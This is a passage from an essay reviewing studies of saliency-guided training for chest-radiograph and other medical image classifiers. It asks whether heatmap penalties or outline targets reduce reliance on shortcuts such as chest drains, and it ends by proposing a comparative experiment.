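| Before guided training | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Evidence has moved | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Only the map has moved | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

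The last two rows have the same loss and the same localisation scores, and only a change to the image distinguishes them. At test time the network has no outline to guide where it puts the signal, but putting it at the top of the lung would often work, since most pneumothoraces are there.

A location penalty also cannot remove a shortcut that lies inside the permitted region. *Look at What Matters* (2026) trained networks to grade diabetic eye disease on images with a planted marker that correlated with severity, then reversed the correlation. When the marker was in a corner outside the retina, a method that masks out everything beyond the retina was almost unaffected, while two others lost 0.157 to 0.220 on a chance-corrected measure of agreement with the true grades. When the marker was inside the retina, all the methods were vulnerable.

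### Reversed correlations in chest radiographs

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, ran an early test of whether better saliency maps accompany better performance. They built two sets of radiographs, each with a strong shortcut. In one, 90% of the training films with cardiomegaly came from one collection and 10% from another. In the other, 90% of the training films with pneumonia showed one view of the chest. They reversed both correlations in the test films, so a classifier that used the shortcut would do badly.

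They compared several ways of using a mask. GradMask and RRR ("right for the right reasons") penalise pixel gradients outside the mask. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises differences between the network's internal features for the shuffled and original images. A simpler control trains only on shuffled images. The table gives averages over ten training runs, and its IoU values are for maps of pixel gradients.

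| | Cardiomegaly, AUROC | Cardiomegaly, IoU | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUROC from far below chance to 0.68, but its maps got slightly worse. On cardiomegaly, the best classifier's maps were no better than the ordinary one's. Without a planted shortcut, ordinary training reached AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.76, and guided training gained at most 0.01 and sometimes did much worse. Viviano and colleagues came to doubt whether saliency maps can show that a classifier has learned the wrong features. They suggest that a filter learned from patterns inside the mask can also respond to similar patterns outside it.

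I would put less weight on the pneumonia maps than they do.

The boxes in this collection cover about 12% of a film, so a randomly placed region of the same size would have an IoU of roughly 0.06. Most of the pneumonia maps score barely above that, and maps so close to chance could hardly track accuracy. The mask for cardiomegaly was also a circle that left out only the edges of the film, so a high IoU there does not mean that the map highlighted the heart. The AUROCs are more informative because they show that some guided training reduces reliance on a shortcut, although they do not establish that the classifier came to depend on the finding instead.

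### When the outline leaves out useful evidence

Parmar, Saab and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, tested guided training without planting a shortcut. They trained pneumothorax classifiers on one collection and tested them on four others, which differed in hospital, patient age or both. Guided training with radiologists' outlines of the pneumothorax as masks lowered the AUROC on all four. The average loss was 6.9 points for ActDiff and 1.3 for RRR, the latter calculated from the four results they list.

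A radiologist told them that the whole edge of the lung matters for this diagnosis, so they drew wider masks that covered it. These raised ActDiff's average by 6.3 points, to just below that of ordinary training. Guided training outperformed ordinary training, by 1.35 points on average, only after they also enlarged the training set from under 1,200 films to about 8,500.

An outline can therefore be too strict, as it was for the classifier that highlighted a blocked vessel instead of an infarct. But a mask along the edge of the lung may include the chest drain, which would let the classifier rely on it again. Parmar and colleagues report one AUROC per collection, and the other hospitals use drains too, so we cannot tell from these results how much of the gain came from drains.

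### Accuracy, saliency precision and coverage

Two papers from 2026 report accuracy and map scores for large numbers of guided classifiers. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, from May, covers 224 DenseNet-121 models trained on seven findings in the VinDr-CXR collection with various penalties and weights. As the weight rose from 0.25 to 1, median accuracy stayed level, but mean accuracy gradually declined and results varied more between models. All-saliency precision rose while annotation coverage fell, so the maps became more concentrated but reached fewer of the boxes.

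Top-saliency precision also fell under a heavier penalty, even though the penalty in this experiment is exactly 1 minus that score. The cut-off may be partly responsible, because it keeps the brightest half of the map, which is too large to fit inside a small box. If the box covers 7.9% of the film, at most 15.8% of the kept area can lie inside it. The penalty as written also counts pixels above the cut-off, and small changes in the map mostly leave that count unchanged, so it gives training little guidance on how to improve the map.

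*Learning from the Right Regions*, from October, uses brightness values instead of a count and raises the cut-off to half of the map's maximum. It trains four networks on 12,000 VinDr-CXR films and tests them on 1,500, covering 14 findings. It measures accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of findings that are flagged.

| | F1, ordinary | F1, guided (α = 1) | All-saliency precision, ordinary | All-saliency precision, guided |
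|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.690 | 0.692 | 0.140 | 0.625 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.617 | 0.654 | 0.052 | 0.551 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.632 | 0.618 | 0.060 | 0.403 |
| Swin-B | 0.683 | 0.699 | 0.095 | 0.570 |

The maps improved substantially, but accuracy hardly changed. Most of the gain in the maps' precision came at the smallest penalty weight, 0.1, which raised EfficientNet-B1 from 0.140 to 0.553. Coverage also rose, for example from 0.234 to 0.436 in ViT-B/32. Accuracy rose in three networks and fell in one, but each result comes from a single training run, and F1 varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between penalty weights.

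The training may have changed more than the maps, even though accuracy stayed level. The test films came from the same collection as the training films, where a shortcut still works, so a classifier that stopped using the shortcut might even lose accuracy. Neither paper tested the classifiers at another hospital or erased the finding to see whether the output depended on it. Both also evaluated the maps with Grad-CAM, the same method used in training. *Learning from the Right Regions* states that better agreement with the boxes does not establish faithfulness.

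### Better maps and unchanged behaviour

Akter and colleagues, also writing in October, make that warning their main argument. Their method trains the classifier to make its heatmap move with the image, so that flipping a brain scan flips its map, and it uses no outlines. Compared with ordinary training, the hit rate on tumours rose from 27.2% to 36.0%, and the share of the map's brightness inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. Accuracy went from 93.6% to 94.9%, but this difference is smaller than the variation between the five groups of patients they tested, so accuracy is best treated as unchanged.

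The faithfulness tests gave conflicting results. With guided training, the insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. A third test, which removes whole regions, gave 0.57 with and without guided training. These tests measure how well a map reflects what its network uses, which may not be the tumour. Even after guided training, the hit rate for pituitary tumours was only 12.7%.

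In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (November 2026), Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel did test what the networks used. They used photographs with items of clothing pasted onto them, rather than medical images, and planted a cue that often matched the type of clothing. The cue was a coloured square in the corner, the kind of background or a tint over the whole image. After training, they measured accuracy on images with a random cue, on images of the clothing alone and on images of the cue alone. A network that no longer relies on the cue should do well on the clothing alone and badly on the cue alone.

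Penalties on the map raised the share of its brightness on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Using the same outlines to blank out everything except the clothing, and also training the networks on these copies of the images, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the networks rely more on the clothing. This method worked best for corner squares and backgrounds, which blanking removes, and poorly for tints, which colour the clothing too. Dembinsky and colleagues report results for the penalty weight that did best on the random-cue test, so all these gains are, if anything, overestimates.

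The penalties acted on pixel gradients, and they improved gradient-based maps much more reliably than maps from occlusion, LIME or SHAP. One would expect this if training had partly worked by changing the maps alone. If the networks had fully switched to using the clothing, covering it should have had more effect, and the occlusion maps should have improved just as clearly. In one case with a strong corner cue, a combination of methods improved accuracy, reliance on the clothing and how the maps looked, but made the maps less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps had shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour had.

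### Outlines as the answer

Developers can also skip the heatmap and train the network to produce the box or outline itself, as they do for detectors. A study-level label associates everything in a film that shows a pneumothorax with "present", including the drain. If the network is trained on outlines instead, most of the drain's pixels are labelled "absent", so training penalizes the network for responding to them in every treated patient.

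Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, compared the two kinds of training on 34,501 radiographs with nine findings. (They are a different team from the one behind XBENCH.) They trained a DenseNet-121 on study-level labels and a detector on boxes. With at least 40% of the training films, the two did not differ significantly on new films from the same source. On films from elsewhere, the detector did better for some findings:

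| AUROC on outside films | Study-level labels | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture, NIH | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Fracture, PadChest | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Nodule, PadChest | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Mass, PadChest | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Pneumothorax, PadChest | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Cardiomegaly, PadChest | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Adding 179,919 films with study-level labels did not give the classifier the same benefit, and its AUROC for nodules on PadChest fell to 0.55. The detector also located findings far better than the classifier, though a location counted as correct only if its IoU was above 0.5, which coarse Grad-CAM maps rarely reach.

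The comparison is confounded because the detector had a different design and used larger images, 768 pixels wide instead of 512. Larger images help most with small findings, where most of the gains were. But they should also have helped on the familiar films, where the detector had no general advantage. Luo and colleagues did not alter images to test what the detector depended on, and they believe it still used shortcuts, though to a lesser extent.

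In *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) tested how much networks relied on the drain. They trained the networks on the SIIM-ACR films, then scored them on the films that show either a pneumothorax without a drain or a drain without a pneumothorax. A classifier that responded only to drains would have an AUROC of 0 on these films.

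| Trained on | AUROC, all films | AUROC, films where the drain misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Study-level labels | 0.909 | 0.455 |
| Boxes | 0.924 | 0.720 |
| Outlines | 0.933 | 0.820 |

Measured over all films, outlines seem to add only two points, which hides the much larger gain. This may also be why pneumothorax improved so little in Luo and colleagues' comparison. Two methods that try to counter shortcuts with only study-level labels reached 0.559 and 0.634 on the misleading films. This agrees with Li and colleagues' results for networks trained on outlines.

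Outlines did not remove the problem completely, perhaps because a drain can overlap the pneumothorax. On photographs of skin lesions with several shortcuts, outlines raised the AUROC from 0.359 to 0.727, but boxes lowered it to 0.305, probably because they included more of the surrounding skin. Shortcuts that tend to overlap the lesion, such as hair, still did the most harm.

The main objection is cost. Saab and colleagues estimate that for 10,000 diseased images, boxes would add $280 and outlines $12,200, assuming one second per click once the radiologist has found the abnormality. These estimates are surely too low. At the same $100 an hour, but at the speed of the one radiologist Pan and colleagues timed on liver scans, boxes would add about $25,000 and outlines about $54,000. But a developer may not need to annotate 10,000 images, since outlines of only 300 pneumothoraces raised the AUROC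 on misleading films by 20 points.

### A comparison that would settle it

None of these studies compares a heatmap penalty with outlines as targets in the same network on the same films, and then checks what each classifier depends on. Pneumothorax would be a good test case, because the outlines exist and the shortcut is known. A convincing experiment would need the following:

1. **Several uses of the same outlines.** One group of networks trains on study-level labels alone, one with a heatmap penalty, one with outlines as targets and one with added images that show only the outlined region. A further group gets a heatmap penalty with the outlines deliberately moved to the wrong place. Each group needs about ten training runs, since results in Viviano and colleagues' experiment varied a lot from run to run.
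2. **Films from hospitals that supplied no training data**, with separate results for patients with and without drains. Telling a sensitivity of 60% from one of 70% takes about 350 untreated pneumothoraces per classifier, or fewer if all the classifiers read the same films.
3. **Edited films**, in which software erases the pneumothorax, the drain or an unrelated area of the same size.
4. **Maps from a method that played no part in training**, such as occlusion.

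The heatmap penalty works if networks trained with the true outlines find more untreated pneumothoraces than networks trained with misplaced outlines or none, and if their output depends more on the pneumothorax and less on the drain. If misplaced outlines shift the heatmaps just as easily and leave accuracy unchanged, training can change a heatmap without changing the diagnosis it is meant to explain. Dembinsky and colleagues propose a similar test with deliberately implausible outlines. If the penalty works but using the outlines as prediction targets works better, a developer who has already paid for the outlines has little reason to use them for the penalty.
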